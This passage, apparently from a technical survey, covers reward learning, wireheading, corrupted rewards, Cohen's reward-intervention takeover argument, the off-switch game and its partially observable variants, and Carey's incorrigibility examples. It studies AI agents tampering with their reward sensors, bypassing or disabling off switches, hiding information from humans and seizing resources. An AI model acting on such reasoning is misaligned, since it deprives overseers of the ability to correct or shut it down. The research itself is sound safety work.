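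The worst-case planner would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will be a better use of the posterior. The true reward also has to be among the candidates. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three probably couldn't express a dislike of lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of candidate true rewards can differ from the set of proxies, so a designer who can only write simple rewards might still have a complicated one in mind. The error model allows for random mistakes but not for a bias that all of a designer's choices share.

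### Value reinforcement learning

A reward signal raises a harder problem than a written reward, because the agent's actions can alter the signal. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) consider an agent that takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. A person or program with the true utility function $u^*$ then issues an *inner reward* $u^*(s)$. The agent receives only an *observed reward* $r$, which equals the inner reward if the sensor is accurate but can take any value if the agent has tampered with the sensor. The state includes the sensor's condition.

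The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, covers what will happen. $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability of each state after an action, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of each observed reward in that state, taking any tampering into account. The second, $C$, is a prior over utility functions. It implies a probability that an honest signal in state $s$ would be $r$,

$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u).$$

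After it observes $r$, the agent rules out every utility function that assigns $s$ a different number, which gives the posterior $C(u\mid s,r)$.

Simply treating the reward as evidence in this way does not reduce the agent's incentive to tamper. Every utility function that remains possible after the update assigns the observed reward $r$ to the current state, so the agent's estimate of the state's utility is always $r$. An agent that maximizes expected utility after learning is therefore identical to one that maximizes the observed reward.

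Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can reach a neutral position or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to $u_1$, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to $u_2$, under which a loss is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. The program can also rig its sensor to always show 1. Its best plan is to lose and rig the sensor, which has a value of 1. A reading of 1 after a loss is possible only under $u_2$, so the program will then be certain that losing was right.

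The proposed remedy is to forbid any action that makes the two sets of beliefs disagree. An action is *consistency preserving* if, for every state it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

If the program loses with an honest sensor, $B$ and $C$ both give a probability of 1/3 to a reading of 1. If it loses with the fixed sensor, $B$ gives that reading a probability of 1 and $C$ still gives it 1/3, so the action is forbidden. The designers only have to compare these two probabilities, without listing the ways of tampering or finding the sensor in the program's internal representation.

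The condition removes the incentive because it fixes the average of what the agent will come to believe. With $B(r\mid s)$ equal to $C(r\mid s)$, the expected posterior is

$$\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u),$$

and the value of an action becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The formula no longer contains the observed reward. Losing is now worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, so the program chooses the neutral position. It can still learn from each reward it receives because, as with an unriggable learning process, only its average belief has to stay the same.

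If an agent maximized this last formula directly, without the restriction on actions, then over several steps its goal would change with every reward. Its present self would therefore have a reason to stop its later selves from learning. The restricted agent has no such reason, because it aims from the start at whatever goal it will have learned.

### What the consistency condition requires

The proof covers one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. It also relies on these assumptions:

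- $B$ and $C$ agree exactly in every state with an honest sensor.
- At least one available action preserves consistency.
- The agent tampers only if it gains by doing so.

The last of these matters because the condition doesn't catch all tampering. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were equally likely, an action that reversed the sign of every reward would pass the check after a loss. The program would have no reason to take this action, but if it did, it would learn the opposite of the truth. (The paper states that reversing the sign, or fixing the reading at 0, also passes when $u_1$ and $u_2$ have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. By the paper's own definition, both pass in the neutral position but not after a loss.) Everitt and Hutter argue that such tampering would usually take effort, so an agent with nothing to gain from it is unlikely to do it by accident.

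Another danger is a utility function that values the sensor reading itself. Such a function is consistent with every observation, even when the sensor has been tampered with, so no reward can be evidence against it. If $C$ gives it enough weight, the agent will tamper with the sensor because it thinks people might want this. The designers can avoid this by using only utility functions that ignore the sensor, or by giving those that depend on it a very low prior.

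They also have to find a $C$ that agrees with $B$. Everitt and Hutter suggest inferring it from a few states where the sensor is certain to be accurate. In the chess example, an accurate sensor would read −1 after a loss with probability 2/3, so $C(u_1)$ must be 2/3. The neutral position would not help determine $C$, since both utility functions value it at 0. In a test with 20 states, seven reward levels and ten utility functions, two well-chosen states with an accurate sensor were enough to recover $C$. An ordinary reward maximizer always went to a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with an accurate sensor.

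### When true and false rewards look the same

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), examines what an agent can learn when some of the rewards it observes are false. In one example, a house robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The agent may therefore see a wrong reward, rather than no reward as in a monitored MDP. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and an unknown corruption function turns this into the reward the agent observes.

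If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the agent can't learn anything about what is good. For any pair that explains its observations, there is another in which each true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. A policy's true returns in the two worlds add up to $t$ over $t$ steps, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. The robot may suspect that the shower's reward is false, but the reward for baking cakes could be the false one instead. This symmetry proves the bound behind Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about irrational people, which is that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible.

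An agent can do badly even when it knows that few of its reward readings are false. Suppose a robot can move freely between ten rooms and stay in any of them. It observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and it knows that at most two readings are false. It settles in the room that shows 1. If that room is really worth 0.1 and the room that shows 0.1 is really worth 1, the robot loses 0.9 at every step. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that treats rewards only as evidence can do as badly here as one that simply maximizes them, because the readings are the same whether or not the two rewards are swapped.

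This is a worst case, and a Bayesian robot might reasonably assign a low probability to the two false readings falling on exactly those rooms. But false readings are especially likely to matter when they are high, because an agent seeks out places with high readings. In a boat-racing game that the paper cites, a trained agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race.

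One partial defence is to choose at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of taking the highest. If the agent can stay in any state, high true rewards are common and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a well-chosen threshold keeps the average regret below about 0.06 per step. The guarantee is much weaker when two of ten rooms are corrupt, because the bound rises to 0.69.

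A better defence is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot observes the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where the sensor fails. If it can ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, the fault doesn't affect the answer. Suppose the sensor fails in at most $q$ states, and its readings from every other state are true. Then the agent can learn the whole reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states (five are enough when $q = 2$), since most of those readings will be true.

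Watching a person's actions provides less protection, since those actions mostly reveal the value of places nearby. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which the robot's uncertainty about rewards, dynamics and its own sensors become entangled. There are two states, and in the second the robot always sees the person take an action that seems to aim at staying there. Half the time, the person ends up in the first state anyway. This has two explanations:

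| | Person prefers the first state | Person prefers the second state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's view of the action | False | Correct |
| What the person is trying to do | Leave | Stay |
| How often the attempt works | Half the time | Half the time |

The two explanations predict the same observations. If the robot thinks its sensors are probably working, it concludes that the person likes the second state and stays there, which may be the worst thing it could do. An independent measurement of how reliably each of the person's actions works would determine which explanation is right, so here the robot could learn what the person wants by studying the dynamics.

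### Testing where the reward comes from

Both defences assume that the agent wants the true reward and treats the signal as evidence of it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, that a capable reinforcement learner might not treat the signal as evidence of the true reward.

In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives as its reward the number the camera sees. Two hypotheses explain all its past rewards equally well. In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera sees. The agent can tell them apart by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It will receive the number on the paper, which refutes the distal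 model. From then on, it will try to control what the camera sees.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six premises:

- A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
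- Experiments to tell them apart are cheap.
- If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some plan would probably give it lasting control over its reward, and it would find that plan.
- It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

One of the second, third and fourth premises can be weak if the other two are strong. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work and, if the proximal model is correct and the camera determines the reward, 1 per step from controlling the camera. Testing this means giving up 0.5 in reward. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of only 0.1%, the expected gain exceeds that loss once more than 1,000 steps remain, since $0.001\times0.5\times1{,}000=0.5$. If the probability is one in a billion, more than a billion steps must remain. This is why Cohen wrote in a later comment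 that a long-lived agent would probably think tampering worth trying even if it found the intended goal quite a bit more plausible.

The last two premises make the conclusion so severe. An agent that merely covered the camera would expect people to switch it off, so Cohen thinks it would tamper openly only if it could also prevent that. After that, it could always use more resources to reduce the remaining risk to its reward. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would leave people no usable energy to survive on. If this is right, a weaker agent's good behaviour is poor evidence about how a stronger one would act.

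### Objections and replies

Cohen gives cases in which the premises fail. A chess program could suppose that winning earns a reward, or that it lives on a planet where a computer scores its games. The second idea is so much more complicated that testing it would never be worthwhile. Experiments would also not be worthwhile for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards. Cohen has also designed an agent that doesn't plan in the way the second premise describes, although he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would be unlikely to produce one.

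The interviewers ask whether designers could teach the agent that covering the camera doesn't count, by covering it in training and pressing a button that marks the reading as false. Cohen replies that this refutes only the simplest proximal model. A model in which the reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button, still fits all the data. Each step like this makes the surviving proximal model a little more complicated. Enough of them might make it too improbable to test, and Cohen would like someone to find out whether they do.

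A more basic objection is that reward might shape an agent without becoming its goal, which challenges the premise that the agent reasons about where its reward comes from. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The interviewers explain the objection by comparing training to dog breeding. If a breeder selects the dogs that perform a trick best, the dogs needn't know about the selection or want it to continue. Turner later specified that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without learning a model of the world.

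Cohen has two replies. First, some tasks require an agent to work out its goal during the task. An agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it could interfere with that observation. Second, he finds it hard to believe that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to. If an agent only wants to win at chess, he would say it has an enormous bias towards the distal model. The disagreement is then about how strong a bias training produces, which can't be settled by argument alone. Everitt and colleagues made the related point in 2019 that, since people can easily see how tampering produces reward, there is no principled reason why a capable learner couldn't.

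A later experiment shows that tampering requires neither long-term planning nor a theory of reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents with PPO, a policy gradient method of the kind Turner's essay covers. The agents received a signal for relieving simulated needs, with a proven cap on the total reward from that signal. Solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked. In both tasks, the agents instead relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. They did worse with a signal they could refill themselves than with no signal. When refilling the signal carried a modest penalty, the agents went back to solving the task.

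This result supports neither side completely. As Turner's reward optimizer would, the agents took the signal and skipped the task, but they also gave up reward they could have earned. That looks more like a habit that training reinforced than a plan to maximize reward. The result is evidence against expecting such agents to leave their reward signal alone, but not evidence for the first two premises of Cohen's argument. The simple fix worked, but on agents that weren't looking for a way around it.

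### What each proposal assumes about the joint prior

The proposals differ in what they treat as uncertain and in how they connect rewards to dynamics:

| Proposal | What the agent is unsure about | How rewards and dynamics are connected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse reward design | The true reward | Only through the designer's choice, in a training environment the robot knows |
| Value reinforcement learning | The utility function, the next state and the observed reward | The utility function is independent of the state |
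| Corrupted reward | The true reward, the corruption and the dynamics | Every combination is possible, apart from limits on the corruption |
| Cohen's argument | Which physical quantity the reward is | Each model of the world comes with its own account of the reward |

The independence in value reinforcement learning can cause problems in ordinary situations. Suppose the delivery robot with correlated beliefs has an accurate sensor that reports −2 on the grass if the owner minds. On soft ground, the robot should expect that report with probability 0.8, but $C$ doesn't depend on the ground and assigns it 0.5. These probabilities differ even though nobody has touched the sensor, so the robot would reject driving on the lawn as if it were tampering.

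The designers could let the robot's beliefs about utility depend on the ground, but the robot would then have to distinguish ground it found from ground it changed. If it laid boards over a soft lawn, the firm surface would not be evidence about whether the owner minds. A check that used only the final state would count the boards as evidence that the owner doesn't mind.

Everitt and Hutter also consider writing down the full joint distribution, including the probability of each observed reward given the state and the inner reward. An agent with that distribution could maximize the inner reward directly, without a consistency check. But they fear that specifying how every state affects the sensor would be too hard in most settings, so they use the check instead.

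Cohen's argument depends on leaving out a hypothesis found in the work on corrupted rewards, that the box shows the true reward and a covered camera gives a false reading. Suppose an agent gives this hypothesis a probability of 99.9%, and gives 0.1% to the hypothesis that the reading is itself the reward. Under both hypotheses, the agent would receive the number on the paper, so the experiment leaves their probabilities unchanged. If honest work keeps the box at 0.5 and neglecting it to control the camera would let it fall to 0.2, controlling the camera is worth about $0.999\times0.2+0.001\times1\approx0.2$, which is less than 0.5, so the agent keeps working. The experiment can rule out the hypothesis that the box shows the true reward only for an agent whose reward is defined as whatever number it receives.

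## Assistance games, where only the human knows the reward

In inverse reward design and value reinforcement learning, a person supplies a reward and the agent interprets it. In an assistance game, the person is a second player who acts in the same environment as the robot.

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it in 2016, the game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ and a reward function $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ with a parameter $\theta$. Both players receive the same reward. The starting state and $\theta$ are drawn together from a distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$, and only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. Both know $T$ and $P_0$.

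Since $P_0$ is a joint distribution, the starting state can be evidence about $\theta$. If protective owners tend to have newly seeded lawns, a delivery robot that sees new seed should raise its probability that the owner minds. But $P_0$ links $\theta$ to a state that both players can see, and can't link it to unknown dynamics, because the robot can already predict the next state, apart from chance and what the human will do.

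### Why the human's actions are evidence

Planning for two players who each have private information is extremely hard in general. In this game, the only private information is $\theta$, which the human learns at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees only what both players see and therefore doesn't see $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that says what to do for each value of $\theta$. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable MDP (an MDP whose state is partly hidden) with $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ states, one for each pair of a world state and a value of $\theta$.

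The human's action is evidence about $\theta$ because the robot knows the rule she is following. If the robot's current belief is $b(\theta)$, then after seeing her take action $a^H$ in state $s$ it has

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H\mid s,b,\theta).$$

The belief and the current state are all that the robot needs to remember.

The human takes the robot's belief into account, so she may act differently than she would alone. In an example from the 2016 paper, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She can make two of either item or one of each. The robot watches her, then makes 90 of either item or 50 of each. If $\theta=0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. A robot that assumed she was working alone would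 then estimate $\theta$ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

Teaching of this kind also helped in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, where robots inferred better rewards from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. A robot that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish reward functions with the same best route.

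With 10 human actions and 20 values of $\theta$, the coordinator still has $10^{20}$ rules to choose from for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to remove this exponential factor without losing optimality. Because the human has full information, an algorithm can work out her best response separately for each $\theta$. The method also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational.

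### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot in an assistance game would leave its off switch alone. The robot can take an action with utility $U$, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting without waiting represents any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch.

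Suppose $U$ is +10 or −10 with equal odds, depending on $\theta$. Acting without waiting is worth 0 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when $U$ is +10, so waiting is worth $\tfrac12\times10+\tfrac12\times0=5$ on average.

In general, let $\pi^H(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action with utility $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi^H(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],0\}.$$

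Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's expected gain from letting the human decide whether to switch it off is never negative if she is rational and knows $U$, the action's value to her. Under the same conditions, the gain is positive if the robot thinks $U$ could have either sign. The result requires her decision to depend on $U$. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, the robot could do at least as well by either acting immediately or switching itself off as by waiting to see whether lightning struck.

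How reliably she decides also matters. Suppose she allows the good action only 73% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time. Waiting is then worth $5\times0.73-5\times0.27=2.3$. A robot that is sure of $U$ has a reason to bypass anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions for a robot that estimates the human's utilities from what she communicates. The robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational, and if she isn't, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

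Designers can make the robot too uncertain. In the 2016 calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Who knows what the action will do

The argument for waiting depends on the human knowing something useful that the robot doesn't. If she is rational, she allows the action when its expected utility is positive given what she knows, so always waiting is worth

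$$\mathbb E\big[\max\{\mathbb E[U\mid\text{what she knows}],\,0\}\big].$$

Suppose the robot knows exactly what she wants, and the +10 or −10 depends instead on an unknown fact about the dynamics:

| What is uncertain | Who knows it | Robot decides alone | Robot always waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\theta$ | Human | 0 | 5 |
| Dynamics | Human | 0 | 5 |
| Dynamics | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamics | Robot | 5 | 0 |

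The off switch can therefore be valuable even if the robot is certain about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that the human may foresee a disaster because she knows a fact the robot doesn't. But if she knows no more about the dynamics than the robot does, the robot gains nothing by waiting for her decision.

Waiting can also gain nothing when only the human knows $\theta$. In the two-room problem, suppose $\theta$ is the room she would like, and neither she nor the robot knows which room the button opens. Pressing is worth $10\rho$ on average whichever room she likes, so knowing $\theta$ doesn't help her decide. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the room she likes and the room the button opens. If she also knows the wiring, she allows the press only when the button opens the room she likes, and waiting is worth $5(1+\rho)$. The gain over the robot deciding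 alone is 5 at $\rho=0$, 2 at $\rho=0.6$ and nothing at $\rho=1$.

When the human knows the dynamics and the robot doesn't, her action is evidence about both the reward and the dynamics. If she allows the press, the robot learns that the button opens the room she likes, but not which room that is. Its beliefs about which room she likes and which room the button opens become perfectly correlated, even if they started out independent. The single-agent reduction still works in principle, but her private information now includes a dynamics parameter as well as $\theta$, so the number of hidden states is multiplied by the number of possible dynamics.

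Kosoy studied such a robot in a setting called delegative inverse reinforcement learning. The robot knows neither the environment nor the reward, but it can hand any decision to an adviser who knows both. Kosoy proved that the robot's regret grows more slowly than the length of the interaction, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

A human who is wrong about the dynamics is harder to fit into the theory, because the game assumes that both players share a correct prior. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by having Nature draw the utility from a distribution that both players know. To help a mistaken human, the robot would also have to infer her internal dynamics model, and it can't separate her beliefs from her wishes using her choices alone.

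Her mistakes also make waiting less valuable. Suppose the robot believes the action is good with probability $p>1/2$, and she misjudges its effects and therefore decides wrongly with probability $\epsilon$. Acting is worth $20p-10$ and waiting is worth $10p-10\epsilon$, so the robot should wait only if $\epsilon<1-p$. A robot that is 80% sure the action is good should wait for someone who is wrong 10% of the time, but not for someone wrong 30% of the time.

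When the robot serves several people who disagree about the dynamics, their disagreement can affect what it should maximize. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, look for policies that can't be changed to make one person better off without making another worse off, where each person's outcome is judged by their own beliefs. They found that the weight on each person's utility should shift towards whoever's prior better predicted the agent's observations. Suppose two people own the lawn and start with equal weight, and one gave soft ground a probability of 80% while the other gave it 20%. After the wheels spin once, the first owner's wishes count four times as much as the second's, although neither owner's preferences have changed.

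### When each side knows something

In practice, the human and the robot often each know something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player see only part of the state. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

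| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Both players know the whole table, so the assistant is sure what the human wants and uncertain only about what the code will do. If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is 2, so she agrees. This policy has an expected payoff of 1.

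The best pair of policies has an expected value of 7/4. The assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This avoids the −5 and gets +3, −1 and +5 in the other three cases. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, for her own benefit. If they could share everything they know, they would also avoid the −1, and the expected value would be 2.

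Garber and colleagues prove that one player can make every decision if the other's observations add nothing to what that player knows about the state. The assistant can therefore always wait when the human is better informed, which generalizes the 2016 result, and never needs to wait when it is better informed itself. If both have the same information, both results apply, so waiting neither helps nor hurts.

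Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions, the code is either type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, which gives a value of 1. If she sees the full number, it should run type A code without asking and wait only when the code is type B, which gives a value of 4/3. She then knows the code is type B whenever the assistant waits, so she can refuse version 1.0 and agree to version 1.1. This plan depends on her being able to tell 1.0 from 1.1.

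Communication can have the same effect. An assistant that can tell the human everything it has seen can always wait. But in some games, giving the assistant one more possible message makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting. The problem remains if the human ignores what the assistant's decision to wait might mean. Giving such a human more information can even lower the payoff, which never happens when both players follow the best pair of policies.

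Garber and colleagues argue that the human may want a say even when the agent calculates that bypassing her serves her interests, because the payoff in the game may not capture everything she cares about. Their model covers a single decision and assumes that the human is rational and that getting her feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

### Hiding information to help

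An assistant that knows more than the human may also have a reason to limit what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) call an action observation-interfering if another action has the same effects and rewards but gives the human a strictly more informative observation.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, the software that lets programs run on graphics processors. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can't send her a message and can only remove versions from the list. The best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that any version she picks will work. She can choose from the list without knowing that it was filtered.

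Removing an entry destroys information when judged as a single action. But a user who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shorter list which versions are compatible, and she couldn't tell that from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies never interferes when the user's knowledge of the policy is taken into account. They also prove that the assistant needn't take any interfering action if it has no private information, or if it can freely tell the human everything.

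The behaviour differs from the error-hiding that Lang and colleagues found in RLHF. Suppose an installation works half the time, and running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. With error logging off, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only after a success, for an average of 0.5. An assistant in this game therefore reveals its errors.

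The assistant may also interfere with what the human sees to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that differ only in a detail she hardly cares about. The assistant could make one of them look like it has graphics processors. Her choice would then reveal a strong preference, which the assistant could use when it later books machines for her. Without this interference, she could signal that preference through her choice only if the two had agreed on a code. If she can send the assistant messages, this incentive to interfere disappears.

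The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary identifies the right one, and the full manual also gives its value. After reading the summary, she expects the right setting to be worth 4, and if she chooses by softmax, she gets 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, she gets 3.86, because she often chooses wrongly when she knows the right setting is worth only 1. This result depends on the softmax model, and Emmons and colleagues suggest testing it with real people.

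They measured the trade-off in a simulated shop with five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers, one visible to the human and the other visible only to the assistant, if at all. The assistant could hide products before the human chose one. Over 30,000 trials per setting, hiding products always lowered the payoff when the assistant had no private information. The more the assistant knew, the more products it should hide, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also discarded what the human knew about it. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product.

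### If the prior is wrong

These results assume that the robot's prior and reward model are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programmer may have made a sign error. The human's parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$, and a safe one is worth 1. With probability 10%, the robot's code uses $2+52\theta$ instead. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, so nothing the human tells it about $\theta$ changes its choice. In 5% of cases the code is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the robot takes an action worth $-50$, which contributes $-2.5$ to the expected value. The other cases contribute at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

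A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot regards the command as a mistake. If the designers hard-code obedience to shutdown commands, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores her. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, but the faulty robot will avoid situations where she can give the command if it can. Designers could compensate the robot with extra reward for being shut down, but Carey shows that too large a reward makes it shut down for no reason, and that a more carefully chosen reward fails if avoiding the command brings even a tiny benefit.

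The robot's model of its own actions can also be wrong. In another of Carey's examples, the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It repeatedly watches the human choose the good action, and its predictions of her behaviour seem perfect. The robot would therefore pass a safety check that compares those predictions with her choices, and would then repeat the bad action forever.

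A wrong correlation has a similar effect, even if the robot's separate beliefs about $\theta$ and the dynamics are right. Suppose the human in the two-room problem knows both which room she likes and which one opens, and that asking her lowers the reward by 2. A robot that believes $\rho=0.8$ values pressing at 8 and asking at $9-2=7$, so it presses. If the true correlation is 0, pressing is worth 0 and asking is worth 3.

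Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on as little of the system as possible, ideally a small module whose code people can verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the button, even if the system's reward function or prior is wrong. Carey thinks one could probably describe such a system as an assistance game, so the objection is to relying on uncertainty alone rather than to the framework.

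### If the robot has nothing left to learn

The incentive to wait also fades as the robot learns. If the robot believes the ±10 action is good with probability $p \ge 1/2$, waiting raises its expected reward by $10(1-p)$. This gain is 5 at 50%, 1 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. If asking lowers the reward by 0.5, the robot stops asking once it is 95% sure. Garber and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the main findings of the original game hold only if getting human feedback doesn't lower the reward.

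Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. Arbital calls the general problem "fully updated deference". Once the robot has accounted for all the evidence it expects to get, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to the human.

A robot with a correct prior does no harm by acting when it is 99% sure, since it will be right 99% of the time. But people want an off switch largely in case the prior is wrong, and a robot with Carey's sign error would become just as confident.

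A better reply is that the human may know more than $\theta$. Even a robot that has learned her preferences perfectly gains by waiting if she can see facts about the world that it can't. This reason to wait lasts as long as her extra knowledge does. It is weakest for robots with better sensors and faster computation than people, the kind Garber and colleagues worry about most.

### Building houses with $10^{400}$ possible goals

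Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger game, based on the video game *Minecraft*. A human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the human sees the house plan, which is one of about $10^{400}$ possible plans. Both players receive a reward of 1 when either places or breaks a block correctly, and −1 when either does so incorrectly.

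PPO, a standard model-free method, did badly. The assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, and the shared reward also depended on the human's actions, so the assistant mainly learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by using a neural network to predict the rewards and the human's next actions, then planning from these predictions with a tree search like that of AlphaZero, a program for board games.

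Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant over 1,000 episodes on houses it hadn't seen in training, with a simulated human trained to imitate people:

| | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

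Once trained, the assistant did as well without the tree search, so the search mattered mainly for learning. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help. They rated it far more helpful than an assistant trained to imitate people, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra row.

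The dynamics of this game are simple. Blocks stay where the players put them, and the rules are the same in every episode, so the assistant is uncertain about the plan and the human's next move. The results show that an assistant can handle enormous uncertainty about $\theta$, but not whether it can handle uncertainty about the effects of its actions.

### Two sets of guarantees from 2026

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a human and an assistant who must learn to work together over $T$ rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference $\theta$ and acts. The assistant sees her action but not $\theta$, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. Her preferences can change from round to round, but their sequence is fixed in advance.

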